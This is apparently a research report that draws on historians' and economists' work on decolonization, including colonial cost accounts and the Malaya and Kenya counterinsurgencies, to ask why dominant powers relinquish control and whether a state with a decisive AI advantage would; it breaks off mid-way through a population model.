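# Why imperial and hegemonic powers give up control over dependents, and whether a state with a decisive AI advantage would

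## What counts as giving up control, and what needs explaining?

Doyle (2025), a political scientist who has compared empires across history, defines empire as effective political control that some societies, called metropoles, impose on others, called peripheries. In 1938 about 644 million people lived in colonies, protectorates and similar territories (Jansen and Osterhammel, *Decolonization as Moment and Process*). Today the United Nations lists seventeen populated territories that do not govern themselves, with about 2 million inhabitants in total. Most of this change, which historians call decolonization, came in the three decades after the Second World War. Another group of states left Moscow's control between 1989 and 1991.

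Some of these countries won independence by fighting. Many others gained it from a state that still had the soldiers and money to stay, at least for some years. Historians and political scientists have long asked why a stronger power would leave in such circumstances. The answer also bears on the newer question of whether a state with a decisive AI advantage would ever give up control over other countries. A decisive AI advantage is a lead in AI large enough for a state to prevail over any other state or coalition in the matters it chooses to contest.

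### Kinds of control

In this report, a dependent is any territory or state whose major decisions another state can make or veto. A colony is a territory that the controlling state, or metropole, claims as its own and runs through its own officials, as the Netherlands ran the East Indies, today's Indonesia. A protectorate keeps its own ruler and some legal identity, while the protecting power takes over defence and foreign affairs. Britain declared a protectorate over Egypt in 1914 and left a sultan on the throne. Both are forms of formal control, meaning the metropole has a legally recognised right to decide.

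A client state is legally sovereign, with a flag, an army and usually a seat at the United Nations, but its government relies on a patron and cannot take major decisions against the patron's will. Communist Poland was a client state of the Soviet Union. The patron has informal control, which is power exercised through money, arms, bases, trade or technology without a legal right to rule. Informal control can be much looser than the Soviet Union's control of Poland. Before 1914, Britain had informal control of varying strength in China, Iran, the Ottoman Empire and parts of Latin America. *Unfinished Decolonisation and Globalisation* (Hack, 2019) places the historian John Darwin in a tradition that treats Britain's formal empire as only one part of a larger British world system.

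A hegemonic power is a state strong enough to set the terms on which other states act without annexing them. The United States after 1945 is the usual example. It had held colonies, but Jansen and Osterhammel describe it as already preferring military bases, temporary occupations and informal influence to ruling territory by then.

Legal labels are a poor guide to whether a power has given up control. Liberia joined the League of Nations in 1919 as a sovereign founding member, although it was effectively a US protectorate. India also joined, while still a colony. Britain recognised Egypt's independence in 1922 but kept troops there and held on to the Suez Canal, so a University of Zurich dataset on sovereignty dates Egypt's real independence to 1956, when the last troops had gone and Egypt took over the canal. The dataset's test is who decides whether foreigners may be present, so a foreign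 base that a sovereign government tolerates does not count against its sovereignty. This rule is sensible, but it assumes an observer can tell whether a government tolerates a base or is compelled to accept it, which is often disputed in client states.

### Defeat, relinquishment and replacement

"The empire ended" can describe three quite different events.

Defeat is the simplest case. Japan ruled an overseas empire from 1895 to 1945, and no liberation movement managed to challenge its rule in the colonies before the end of the war. American military power then destroyed the whole empire at once, so, as Jansen and Osterhammel note, Japan had no chance to decide to retreat. We therefore can't tell from its defeat whether an undefeated Japan would still have thought Korea worth holding in 1960.

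Relinquishment is a dominant state's decision to end control that it could have kept at some sacrifice. Britain's exit from the Gold Coast, which became Ghana in 1957, is an example. British officials and soldiers were still in place, and the British government arranged the handover with local politicians. Such a decision is evidence of a government's motives because the government had an alternative and rejected it. If we can work out what staying would have required and what the government expected to lose by leaving, we can begin to explain its choice.

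In the remaining type of case, the dominant state drops formal control and keeps, or tries to keep, informal control. In Egypt in 1922, for example, Britain gave up its protectorate but kept the canal. Such a choice shows more specifically which parts of control the state valued and which it was glad to be rid of. Counting these cases as full releases overstates how readily powers give up control, and much of the argument about decolonization after 1945 depends on how many of the independences were of this kind.

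A state that fights for years before losing a dependent shows that it valued the dependent at least as much as the lives and money the war was taking. Its defeat doesn't show what would have made it leave willingly, which is what needs explaining. "At some price" also covers a wide range, and near the top of it relinquishment and defeat are hard to tell apart. France, for example, left Algeria in 1962 after eight years of war, though the rebels had not beaten its army in the field.

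### The chronology

Klose, in *Decolonization and Revolution*, divides the history into four phases.

The earliest wave of independence ran from 1776 to 1826 and freed most of the Americas. After the Seven Years' War, London and Madrid both tightened fiscal control over their American possessions to relieve strained treasuries, and settlers who had thought of themselves as English or Spanish turned against them. Britain recognised the United States in 1783. In Haiti, formerly Saint-Domingue, people who had been enslaved drove off Spanish, British and French forces and declared independence in 1804. Napoleon's occupation of Spain in 1808 left Spanish America without a functioning imperial government, and by 1826 Spain had lost all its mainland colonies. Brazil separated from Portugal in 1822 with much less bloodshed, under a Portuguese prince. Most of these were defeats for the imperial powers.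 Outside Haiti, power passed to people of European descent, and the indigenous population gained little.

From 1839 to 1931 Britain gave its settler colonies in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa self-government in stages. According to Klose, London wanted to keep them inside the empire and have them share its growing costs. It had learned from 1776 that early concessions could prevent a revolt. An imperial power may therefore loosen control over a colony in order to preserve it, and the colony may still become independent.

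The First World War broke up the land empires. The Habsburg Empire disappeared and the Ottoman Empire shrank to what became the Turkish Republic. The Russian Empire also collapsed, but most of it came back together as the Soviet Union. Few of the peoples affected gained their new status because their former rulers chose to grant it, and many did not become independent, because the victors took over Germany's colonies and the Ottoman lands of the Middle East as League of Nations mandates.

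Asia and Africa followed between 1945 and 1975. India and Pakistan became independent in 1947 and Indonesia in 1949. In 1960 alone, eighteen new members joined the United Nations. Portugal's empire, the oldest of the European overseas empires, was the last to dissolve, in 1975. The membership of the United Nations gives a rough measure of the pace:

| Year | UN member states |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 51 |
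| 1957 | 82 |
| 1975 | 144 |
| Today | 193 |

Counts of colonies show the same fall, although the totals depend on what one counts. Jansen and Osterhammel give 163 colonies in 1913, 68 in 1965 and 33 in 1995. Our World in Data's *A century ago, around half of today's independent countries were European colonies* gives 97 European overseas colonies for 1925.

The Soviet Union gave up control of its client states in Eastern Europe in 1989, and its own republics became independent by the end of 1991. Scholars disagree about whether this was decolonization. Klose treats it as the fourth phase of decolonization. Jansen and Osterhammel would keep it separate because the republics belonged to no worldwide movement, racism played hardly any part, and local people already ran the republics through the Communist Party to a degree unknown in the overseas empires. These are good reasons for caution when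 comparing what happened inside the dependents, but they matter less to a study of the dominant state, since Moscow had controlled these countries and then stopped.

### Where the causes might lie

Historians sort the causes of decolonization by where they arose. Metropolitan causes lie in the governing state's budget, parties, public opinion and plans. Peripheral causes lie in the dependent, above all the growth of independence movements. International causes come from elsewhere, such as rival powers or the United Nations. Klose reports growing support for a model that explains decolonization by how all three interacted.

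Jansen and Osterhammel use nearly the same division (they call the levels imperial, local and international) and set out five explanations that historians have based on it. In the transfer-of-power account, European administrators prepared colonies for self-rule and handed over power when the colonies were ready. In the national-liberation account, the colonised overthrew their rulers, and any willingness of the rulers to leave was secondary. In the neocolonial account, metropoles dropped direct rule once they saw that companies and local partners could secure the same profits more cheaply. In the unburdening account, governments shed possessions that had become expensive, risky and unpopular. In the world-politics account, the American and Soviet superpowers were decisive, and London and Paris had only some tactical freedom in how they adjusted.

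These accounts disagree mostly about who was acting, but the causes they separate overlap in the dominant state's decision. A rebellion is a peripheral cause, but the cabinet in the metropole has to pay for troops to fight it. Pressure from Washington is an international cause, and it may threaten a loan to the same government. A government that leaves has weighed all of these together, so it is useful to ask how much each one weakened the case for staying. Jansen and Osterhammel also warn that it is naive to ask why overseas empires ended at all. Better questions are comparative, such as why release came at one time and not another, or why it was peaceful in one place and violent in the next.

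### Strang's test of timing

Strang (1991), in *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, took up the question of timing for the Western overseas empires as a whole, across almost five centuries. The study's basic quantity is the rate of decolonization, which in its simplest form is a fraction:

rate in a given year = dependents that became independent that year ÷ dependents that existed when the year began

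If a year begins with 80 dependents and 8 of them leave during it, the rate is 10 percent. Strang's analyses were nonparametric, meaning that they did not assume the rate followed any particular curve. One can sort the same events by calendar date or by the dependent's age, which is the time since it came under foreign rule.

The rate varied greatly between historical periods but hardly at all with how long a dependency had been held. For example, Malta had been British since 1814 and Cyprus only since 1878, but Cyprus became independent in 1960 and Malta just four years later.

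At any given date, old colonies were no more likely to become independent than young ones. They should have been more likely to if colonies left because they had developed the schools, towns, newspapers and local professional class needed to govern themselves, or to make themselves ungovernable. Strang concludes that the processes at work were mainly external to the dependent. This is evidence against the more self-congratulatory versions of the transfer-of-power account, in which European tutelage prepared each colony for independence. It fits explanations in which something changed for many dependents at once. Strang names three: the presence of a hegemonic power, the rise of anti-colonial political argument, and diffusion, in which one territory's independence makes the next more likely.

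A cause "external to the dependent" could still be either of two of the three kinds, because the metropole is external too. A fall in Britain's willingness to pay and a rise in American pressure would both appear as a change of period. Strang's later paper, *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization* (1994), places part of the explanation in the metropole. It argues that states which had widened citizenship at home could neither extend it fully to their colonies nor comfortably crush movements modelled on their own.

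Age is also a crude proxy for conditions inside a territory. Wimmer and Feinstein (2010), in *The Rise of the Nation-State across the World, 1816 to 2001*, followed 145 of today's countries from 1816 until each became a nation-state, including the land empires and countries that were never colonised. Railways and literacy, their measures of modernisation, did not reliably predict the date, which fits Strang's result. But once a territory had a national organisation, its yearly odds of becoming a nation-state were roughly three times as high. This local cause starts at different ages in different places, so a comparison by age would largely miss it.

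Their data also weaken two of Strang's three explanations. The worldwide diffusion effect disappears without the years after 1955, which include most of African decolonization, and they found no robust effect of hegemony. The effect of diffusion within a single empire held up. They also warn more generally that a surge in independence after 1945 can't show which cause produced it. The United States grew more powerful, the world economy expanded, the United Nations took shape and colonies lost popularity in Britain and France, all within a few years of one another, and the surge is consistent with each of these causes.

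### Power that went unused

A metropole's strength does not by itself explain whether it keeps its dependents. Wimmer and Feinstein measured each metropole's share of world power with an index of military spending, soldiers, steel output, energy use, population and urbanisation. Before 1915, each additional percentage point was associated with about 14 percent lower yearly odds of a dependent becoming a nation-state. After 1914, the odds were about 3 percent lower, and the relationship was only borderline significant. From the 1970s it reversed, largely because the Soviet republics left while Moscow still had a very large share of the world's military and economic power.

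By this measure, Moscow could have fought or co-opted the independence movements. Britain and France planned their departure from much of sub-Saharan Africa and eventually supported it. Wimmer and Feinstein allow that the Kremlin may already have been too weak at home to use the power it had on paper. Annual data cannot settle whether it was. The phrase "could have held" therefore needs care, because a government may have the means of coercion but lack the political ability to use them.

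Research has concentrated on the dependents rather than the powers that controlled them. Lynn Tesser observes in the introduction to *Rethinking the End of Empire* that studies of secession and nationalism have explained a good deal about how new states arise, but scholars of international relations have not explored why a world that tolerated empires came to accept an order of nation-states. The cases that most need explaining are those in which a government still had the officials, troops and money to keep control, but decided that control was no longer worth the burden its predecessors had accepted for generations.

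## Did empires let go because dependents stopped paying?

In the unburdening account of decolonization, governments shed possessions that had become too expensive. This is the easiest explanation to check, because governments keep financial records. The idea that colonies lose money is much older than decolonization. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that Britain got nothing but loss from ruling its colonies. J. A. Hobson, an English critic of imperialism, argued in 1902 that the empire helped rich Britons to invest abroad rather than at home, and that this left British workers worse off. Yet Britain held India for 171 years after Smith wrote, and most of its African colonies for more than fifty years after Hobson did. If poor returns ended the empires, either the returns became much worse in the twentieth century or governments began to care about them more.

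A colony's profit is not quite the right figure for testing this, since some of the profit would survive independence. What matters is the difference that control makes:

gain from control = what the metropole earns with control − what it would still earn after release

A government that cared only about money would give up a dependent once it expected the gain from control to stay below the cost of the soldiers, officials and subsidies needed to keep the dependent obedient. The gain from control can be small even when trade with a colony is large, if the same trade would continue after independence. If this explanation is right, releases should follow a fall in the gain or a rise in the cost, and each empire should release its least profitable dependents first.

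### Whose gain?

The answer depends a good deal on whose money one counts. A treasury receives taxes and pays for garrisons and grants. Most colonial governments paid their officials from local taxes, so in quiet years a colony might have almost no effect on the metropole's budget.

Colonies also produced private gains. *Colonialism on the Cheap* (Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 1925 European settlers made up 9 percent of the population of French North Africa and received 49 percent of its income. In Indochina they made up 0.1 percent of the population and received 9 percent of the income. Most of this money never passed through the French budget, and whatever settlers spent locally never reached France. But it gave a well-organised group of French citizens a strong reason to oppose withdrawal, whether or not the colonies made money for the treasury.

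The gain to the whole economy is the hardest to estimate, because it requires guessing what the same capital, labour and ships would have earned elsewhere. Kristian Niemietz's book for a free-market think tank, summarised in the IEA's *The Economic Case Against Colonialism*, puts colonial trade at 7 to 15 percent of British GDP at its peak. Niemietz adds that much of this trade might have happened without British rule. That is plausible for the years after 1945, when most countries would trade with anyone, but less so for periods when rival empires shut out each other's merchants.

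India shows how much these accounts can differ. In a lecture, Daunton (2023) recounts the Indian economist Dadabhai Naoroji's complaint that Britain was draining £30 million a year from the country. Indian taxpayers funded salaries, pensions and loan interest that people in Britain received and spent. The British treasury gained almost no revenue from India, while retired officials and bondholders did well.

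The economic historian Angus Maddison later measured the drain by India's export surplus, the amount by which its exports exceeded its imports. Between 1868 and 1938 the surplus was 0.9 to 1.7 percent of India's income, or 0.5 to 1.1 percent of Britain's. The Netherlands drew a far larger share of its income from Indonesia, between 5.5 and 8 percent. After 1945 the Dutch fought to get Indonesia back, while Britain left India without a war. The money explanation would predict this difference, but two cases are weak evidence, and the countries differed in many other ways.

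India's trade surplus with Britain lasted until independence in 1947, so by that measure India was still paying, but judged by who owed whom, it had stopped. Britain had bought Indian supplies and used Indian troops during the Second World War largely on credit, and by 1945 it owed more than £1 billion to India, which had previously been its debtor. This removed one reason for Britain to stay, but Britain would have owed the money whether or not it left.

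### The dispute over Britain's books before 1914

Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback's *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986) is the most ambitious attempt to audit the British Empire, covering 1860 to 1912. *Imperialism* (Balachandran 1990), a long review of the book, describes its method and results.

Davis and Huttenback used the records of 482 British-owned firms to compare the profits of businesses operating at home, in the empire and in foreign countries. In most sectors the empire firms were the most profitable until the early 1880s. They then fell behind both other groups until the early 1900s, and finished the period slightly ahead of firms at home. Only about a tenth of Britain's overseas investment went to dependent colonies, so moving that money elsewhere would barely have changed the average return.

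Britain's record fits poorly with a simple link between falling profits and giving up control. Profits in the empire were relatively poor from the early 1880s to about 1900, but Britain took Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and Rhodesia in those years.

Most of the empire's cost to Britain was for defence. Britain spent more per head on its armed forces than other developed countries, and its colonies spent less than comparable countries outside the empire. Defence cost each British resident just over £1 a year. If Britain had spent at the French and German level, each resident would have saved £0.63 a year. Adding subsidies brought the total cost of the empire to £0.71 a head, and adding the cheap loans and purchasing services that the colonies got in London brought it to £0.95.

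Davis and Huttenback then went through the shareholder registers of 260 firms to find out who benefited. Landed families, other members of the elite and London businessmen favoured empire shares most, while the middle classes paid a disproportionate part of the taxes. By their account, the empire moved income from the middle class to the upper class, so the people closest to government could gain even if the average taxpayer lost. Patrick O'Brien reached a similar conclusion in 1988.

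Paul Kennedy (1989) and Avner Offer (1993) replied that both studies overstated the military cost. The £0.63 figure depends entirely on what Britain would have spent without an empire, and the French and German budgets are a doubtful guide to that. Both countries filled their armies with conscripts, whose low pay hid part of the real cost. Britain also imported much of its food and would have wanted a large navy even without colonies. One British official, recalling the empire's heyday, had never heard of anyone trying to calculate the naval cost of defending each colony separately, because fleets move from place to place.

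Balachandran adds that Davis and Huttenback gave trade only three pages and no estimates, and said little about the flow of money back into London. These are large gaps for a book that concludes that the colonies gained and the British taxpayer paid. Kennedy's and Offer's criticism seems right to me about defence, so the net result before 1914 is uncertain and probably not far from zero.

The dispute also covers only the years before the First World War. Kennedy allowed that the cost argument might be stronger for the 1930s and stronger still for the 1950s, the decade that matters for explaining why empires let go. The French records are much better for that decade.

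### Marseille, Cartier and the French archives

In 1956 the journalist Raymond Cartier toured French Africa for the magazine *Paris Match* and came back doubting that the colonies were worth the money. He argued that France could spend it better at home, and that the Netherlands was more prosperous than before even though it had lost Indonesia in the worst conditions. This view, called *cartiérisme*, appealed to conservatives who had supported the empire and had no particular sympathy with anti-colonial movements.

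The economic historian Jacques Marseille gave the argument its scholarly form in 1984. He noticed that almost all French colonies, except Indochina, imported more than they exported year after year, and concluded that France was covering the difference through public grants and loans and through private investment. He argued that the empire was therefore a burden, and that it slowed the modernisation of French industry by absorbing capital that would have earned more in France. Many historians accepted this for decades.

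Cogneau and colleagues collected colonial accounts, French ministry accounts and colonial loan records from 1833 to 1962, for territories with about 94 percent of the empire's population. They counted administration in Paris, military spending, civil grants and the benefit of cheap loans. They also assumed that Algeria and West Africa never repaid what they owed at independence, which may overstate France's generosity. They left out 1940 to 1945 because the military records for those years are too sparse.

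| Period | French public spending on the empire, % of French GDP | Development aid within that total, % of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–1869 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1870–1919 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 1920–1939 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 1946–1962 | 3.2 | 0.58 |

Over the whole period, France spent 1.3 percent of its GDP on the empire, and 82 percent of that spending was military. For more than a century, it ran one of the largest empires for about half a percent of its national income, but after 1945 the cost rose fivefold. At the height of the wars in Indochina and Algeria, the empire absorbed up to 16 percent of central government spending, and civil subsidies never accounted for more than 4 percentage points of that.

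What of the trade deficits? A country's payments to and from the rest of the world must sum to zero, which for a French colony means roughly this:

trade balance + French subsidies + French military spending inside the colony − debt repayments + new loans and investment + all other flows = 0

Marseille inferred from the colonies' trade deficit that subsidies and investment must be large, but he left out military spending. A French army in Algeria bought food, rented buildings and paid wages, all of which brought French money into the colony. Averaged over the empire and the whole period, the trade deficit was 5.1 percent of the colonies' GDP, and military spending inside the colonies was 6.7 percent, more than enough to cover it. Civil subsidies were much smaller than the deficits everywhere except in Equatorial Africa and Cameroon.

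To reach the 6.7 percent figure, Cogneau and colleagues assumed that 50 percent of the military budget reached the colonies during the two independence wars, 75 percent during several earlier campaigns and the First World War, and 90 percent otherwise. The result is fairly robust, since using 50 percent throughout lowers the figure to 5.1 percent, which still matches the trade deficit.

With the soldiers included, the accounts imply a net private outflow from the colonies instead of a large inflow of private capital. This outflow, which the records do not show, came to 4.5 percent of colonial GDP and consisted chiefly of dividends to French owners and savings that settlers and officials sent home. In Equatorial Africa, where private companies held brutal concessions over whole regions, it reached 20 percent of GDP in the 1910s. The outflow is calculated as a residual, so it absorbs the errors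 in all the other items and deserves less confidence than the budget figures. If it is even roughly right, some French people were taking a good deal out of the colonies in the same years that Marseille thought France was pouring money in.

Marseille was right that French taxpayers were paying heavily by the 1950s. He was wrong about what they were buying, which was mostly war.

### Did the worst bargains go first?

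The French figures can also be used to test whether France released its most costly colonies first. In an earlier study, published in 2014, Élise Huillery, one of the four researchers, found that French West Africa, a federation of eight present-day countries, took only 0.29 percent of annual French public spending, including 0.05 percent for its development. French taxpayers supplied about 2 percent of the federation's public revenue, and Africans paid for nearly everything else, including the high salaries of French officials. All the French colonies south of the Sahara, including Madagascar, accounted for 13 percent of the cost of the empire.

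Algeria alone accounted for half of France's colonial costs, while West Africa cost it next to nothing. Yet nearly all the sub-Saharan colonies became independent in 1960, and Algeria, home to by far the most French settlers, followed only in 1962 after eight years of war. If cost had driven these decisions, France should have given up Algeria early and kept West Africa.

Algeria and Indochina became France's most expensive dependents because their people rebelled and France chose to fight. Between the world wars, Algeria had accounted for about 25 percent of colonial spending, roughly its share of the empire's economy, and Indochina for 10 percent. For most of the colonial period, Indochina paid more into French public funds than it received in civil subsidies. War spending reflects how much a government wants to stay as well as how heavy its burden is, so we can't simply treat high spending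 as pressure to leave.

### Macmillan's profit and loss account

The British government once asked this question directly. Harold Macmillan became prime minister in January 1957, weeks after the Suez expedition failed, having run the Treasury for the previous year. On 28 January he wrote to Lord Salisbury, who chaired the cabinet's Colonial Policy Committee, to ask which colonies would soon be ready for independence, or would demand it so insistently that Britain could not refuse. He also asked for "something like a profit and loss account" for each colony, to judge whether Britain was "likely to gain or to lose by its departure".

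This is the right question because it compares keeping a colony with losing it. Macmillan added that ministers must weigh the answer against political and strategic considerations. Salisbury circulated the request to colleagues the next month as the Colonial Policy Committee's *Future constitutional development in the colonies* (1957).

Alan Lennox-Boyd, the colonial secretary, had by then told Salisbury he assumed that by "independence" Macmillan mostly meant internal self-government, with Britain keeping defence and foreign affairs. This was a generous reading, since Macmillan had written of colonies leaving the Commonwealth altogether.

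The officials worked through the spring and summer. The Colonial Office produced a reference document on the territories, a summary of Britain's responsibilities and a paper on the colonies' balance of payments, their savings in London and the aid they received. Norman Brook, the cabinet secretary, signed the main report in September. The officials concluded that "the economic considerations tend to be evenly matched" and were unlikely to decide whether a territory should become independent.

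They had reasons to think the economic arguments were evenly balanced. The colonies traded heavily with Britain and kept large sterling deposits in London, which helped support the pound. Britain was spending a little over £50 million a year on developing them, but five-sixths of the development budget came from the colonies' own taxes and loans, and much of it went on British goods and experts. Even this modest help was new. British officials explained in a government paper on Africa, reprinted by Politicsweb, that before the Second World War nobody normally expected a colonial power to finance its colonies' development. A writer in Africa South, arguing for more aid soon after the 1959 election, complained that Britain's colonial development and welfare scheme had cost less in its whole life than a single year of subsidies to British farmers.

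The one serious economic danger the Treasury saw was staying too long. Officials thought that if Britain held on for selfish reasons after a territory was ready for independence, the damage would be far greater than any that could follow from a friendly handover like Ghana's. This is an economic argument for leaving, but it applies only if the colony's people would resent being made to wait.

Brook himself advised Britain to slow down. He wrote that it would gain no credit from launching "immature, unstable and impoverished units" that might tempt its enemies. The report named only Nigeria, the Central African Federation, the West Indies and Singapore (if it joined Malaya) as likely to become independent within ten years. Officials expected significant progress in internal self-government over the same period in fourteen territories, including Singapore, Kenya, Uganda, Tanganyika and Cyprus.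 Uganda was the only one where they warned that Africans might press for independence by 1967. By the end of 1967, eleven of the fourteen had left British rule.

Officials did not treat a colony's lack of value as a reason to give it up, either. In early 1958 a committee under Brook agreed that British Honduras, today's Belize, had no economic or strategic value. The members still rejected withdrawal because they thought it would leave a vacuum and unsettle other colonies.

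*The Conservative Government and the End of Empire, 1957-1964* (Hyam and Louis, 2000), an edition of official documents, describes the officials' answer as a rebuff. Any hopes Macmillan had of speeding up the transfers of power, except in Cyprus, were put on hold for two years. In Hyam and Louis's account, the colonial empire unravelled as soon as he won the October 1959 election, by an unexpectedly solid margin. Macmillan replaced Lennox-Boyd with Iain Macleod, who was willing to move much faster. Nigeria and Cyprus became independent in 1960, Sierra Leone and Tanganyika in 1961, Uganda and Jamaica in 1962, and Kenya in 1963.

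Macmillan may already have made up his mind in January 1957 and wanted the audit as cover. His year at the Treasury may well have made him quicker than his colleagues to see the colonies as a cost. If so, the figures didn't support his case, and he acted anyway once he was politically secure. Hyam and Louis identify an election as the turning point, and no new accounts came with it. Goldsworthy (1968), in *Colonial Affairs in British Politics, 1945-1959*, attributes the new pace to the experience of the postwar years, when colonial politicians had become more assertive and ministers came to fear more unrest than Britain could contain. He notes that the government knew many special interests would suffer and went ahead anyway.

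The "evenly matched" verdict probably still had some weaker effect. If officials had reported that Kenya or Nigeria earned Britain a fortune, Macmillan would have had much more trouble getting his own party to accept withdrawal. Low returns removed an argument for staying, but they don't explain when Britain left.

### When the bill rose

The cost of empire had long been low, but it jumped after 1945. For France, war explains most of the increase, and the next section covers why fighting colonial revolts became so expensive. But costs also rose where France was not fighting a major war. Outside Algeria and Indochina, French public spending on the empire rose from 0.39 percent of GDP between the wars to 0.69 percent between 1946 and 1960. Military spending there rose only from 0.35 to 0.40 percent, and nearly all the rest of the increase was civilian.

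Cogneau and colleagues connect France's new spending in its colonies to the threat to colonial rule. France set up a large investment fund for sub-Saharan Africa in 1946, when more and more people were questioning its right to rule, and launched a second programme in Algeria in 1958, in the middle of the war. At its peak, this spending was worth 10 percent of GDP in West and Equatorial Africa and 16 percent in Algeria.

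In 1946 France extended citizenship to the people of its colonies, which also gave them a new way to ask for money. The historian Frederick Cooper has shown how African trade unions then used France's language of equality to claim the wages and family allowances that French workers received. An empire can be cheap while its subjects have no claim to the metropole's standard of living. Once officials had conceded that Africans were citizens, the cost of treating them as such had no obvious limit. This prospect alarmed Cartier's readers, and much of the cost they feared was still in the future.

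The cost explanation is right that the empires became more expensive before they ended, at least in the French case. But the increase came mainly from subjects who fought or demanded equal treatment, and much less from any decline in what the colonies yielded. Returns had been poor across much of the British and French empires for a century, so they can't explain why the empires let go in one particular decade.

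There was also no level of spending at which governments reliably gave up. Portugal's wars in Africa cost it 3.5 percent of GDP a year between 1960 and 1974, while France's military spending on its empire averaged 2.55 percent between 1946 and 1962. Portugal was poorer and spent a larger share of its GDP for almost as long, but its government was still fighting when its own army officers overthrew it in April 1974.

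## Why did holding a population down become more expensive?

Empires were cheap to run as long as colonised people did most of the work. Chiefs and village headmen collected the taxes, and local recruits filled the police and the colonial regiments, usually at local wages. When enough of these people stopped cooperating, the imperial power had to send its own soldiers and officials or leave.

### Ruling through other people

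Most earlier theories of imperialism had looked for its causes in Europe. In a 1972 essay, the historian Ronald Robinson asked how "a handful of European pro-consuls" had managed the many different societies of Asia and Africa, and how fairly small nationalist elites then persuaded them to go. His answer to both questions was local intermediaries, whom he called collaborators. These are the people in a dependent territory who govern, police and collect taxes for the dominant state. According to *Cooperation and Empire* (Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues), he argued that the European powers needed collaborators' help to create and preserve their empires, and that this help eventually contributed to the empires' dissolution.

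On this view, colonial rule was an exchange. A chief or clerk gave the colonial state his knowledge of who owned which field, his command of the local language and the use of what authority he had. In return he got a salary, protection from rivals or freedom to treat the people below him as he liked. The metropole paid for this arrangement and for a small reserve of force in case it failed.

Either side could undermine the exchange. A chief who collected an unpopular tax might lose his followers, and a nationalist party that looked likely to win could offer a clerk a better career than the British could. Bührer and colleagues argue that colonial governments lost touch with their subjects by replacing chiefs with a colonial bureaucracy from the late nineteenth century, and they count this replacement among the main causes of decolonization.

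The cost of controlling a colony could rise much faster than the number of local intermediaries who quit or defected. A British constable sent to replace a Kenyan one in a village would have been paid far more, would have understood little of what he overheard in the market, and might have needed a guard himself. If the Kenyan constable had joined the rebels, they would also have gained his rifle and his knowledge of the police.

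Bührer and colleagues think Robinson separated colonisers from colonised too sharply and focused too much on elites. They prefer the word "cooperation", partly because "collaboration" suggests treason to readers in formerly occupied or colonised countries. But they warn that "cooperation" can make coercion sound friendly. Colonial states usually turned to violence when cooperation failed.

The theory could also be circular, because one can always conclude from a colony's independence that its intermediaries must have defected. Testing it requires separate evidence of the defections, or at least of how many soldiers and police the metropole needed to replace the missing cooperation.

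### What it took in Malaya and Kenya

British-ruled Malaya is a useful case because the records cover both the forces used and the money spent. In June 1948 guerrillas of the Malayan Communist Party shot dead three European managers of rubber estates, and the colonial government declared a state of emergency that lasted until July 1960. *The Malayan Emergency in Retrospect* (Komer, 1972), a study for the US Defense Department, reports that the party drew almost entirely on the Chinese minority and had no outside aid. The party never had more than about 8,000 armed guerrillas.

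By early 1952 the government had 28,000 soldiers in Malaya, 26,000 regular police and 40,000 special constables, together about twelve times the guerrillas' peak number. Another 99,000 or so served as part-time auxiliaries, and the Home Guard later grew to about 200,000. Deery (2007), in *Malaya, 1948*, gives a higher troop count of nearly 50,000 for October 1950.

The numbers were so lopsided because guerrillas choose where to strike, while a government has to guard every mine, estate and village they might attack. To cut the guerrillas off from food and recruits, the authorities also registered the whole adult population, rationed food in suspect areas and moved half a million Chinese squatters into guarded settlements, all of which required clerks and guards.

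Komer puts the extra cost of the Emergency at $722 million over twelve years. Malaya paid two-thirds of this, mostly out of its revenue from tin and rubber exports. Britain's share was £84 million, of which £68 million was the extra cost of keeping troops in Malaya rather than at their home stations. Deery gives far higher figures of at least £520 million for Britain and, by an official estimate, £700 million in all.

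Much of the gap probably comes from the soldiers' ordinary pay and equipment, which Komer leaves out on the assumption that Britain would have paid for them anyway. As with the navy before 1914, the true cost depends on whether Britain would have kept the regiments in any case. Komer's figure is better if it would have, and Deery's is closer if it would have disbanded them.

Even the lower figure was a heavy burden for Malaya, where the Emergency took 40 percent of government spending in 1952. Yet Komer considers the campaign remarkably cheap, mainly because local people did so much of the work. By 1956 only 1,800 of the more than 160,000 civil servants were European. The police and the part-time forces suffered about twice as many casualties as the army.

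Britain kept the cooperation of these intermediaries partly by promising to leave. General Gerald Templer, who took charge in 1952, promised independence once the guerrillas were beaten, and the National Army Museum credits this promise with winning over many nationalists. Malaya became independent in August 1957, almost three years before the Emergency ended.

The cost of the war does not explain Britain's departure well, because Malaya's emergency spending peaked at $89 million in 1953 and had fallen to $40 million by 1957, the year of independence. Historians disagree about how much the revolt mattered. Deery quotes A. J. Stockwell's judgement that it probably did not by itself determine the speed or manner of Britain's departure, and reports that Karl Hack considers the question unanswerable. Malaya shows most clearly that by the 1950s a metropole could still find people to fight for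 it, but many of them expected independence in return.

Kenya had no such promise at first, and the British government paid more of the cost. The Mau Mau rebellion began in 1952, mainly among the Kikuyu, Kenya's largest ethnic group. According to the National Army Museum, defeating it took 10,000 British and African soldiers, 20,000 police and 25,000 members of a Kikuyu Home Guard. *The Enemy Within* (Branch, 2007) stresses that these loyalists came from the same communities as the rebels and that allegiances were often ambiguous, which made the loyalists valuable but hard to trust. More than 10,000 Mau Mau died, and unofficial estimates are much higher.

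The colony paid for the war itself at first, but it could not afford to fight a serious revolt alone, and British taxpayers had to make up the difference. By June 1954 the Emergency had cost about £14.3 million, and ministers told Parliament that none of this had come from British funds (Hansard 1954). Less than two years later, Britain had provided £21 million and was planning to add £6 million (Hansard 1956). Spending reached £16.5 million in the financial year 1954–55 (Hansard 1958), about a third of what Britain was spending each year on developing all its colonies combined in 1957.

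The rebellion was largely over by the end of 1956, and Kenya became independent seven years later. As in Malaya, Britain won the war and left. A government that has just put down a revolt has good reason to think about what the next one would cost, but neither case proves that this was the deciding reason Britain left.

### More people, more subversion

Revolts broke out in several empires within a few years of each other. *Population Increase, Extralegal Appropriation, and the End of Colonialism* (Grossman and Iyigun, 1993) suggests population growth as a common cause. Africa's population rose by more than 150 percent between 1900 and 1971, and Java's by about 90 percent between 1916 and 1960.

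Their model colony has N identical families and R equal farms, each run by a European company. A family divides its time between working for wages and what Grossman and Iyigun call extralegal appropriation, meaning banditry or similar ways of taking the companies' profits. It chooses whichever pays better. If the average family spends a fraction B of its time on theft, the companies lose this fraction of their gross profits, up to a maximum of 1:

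β = φ × B × N/R

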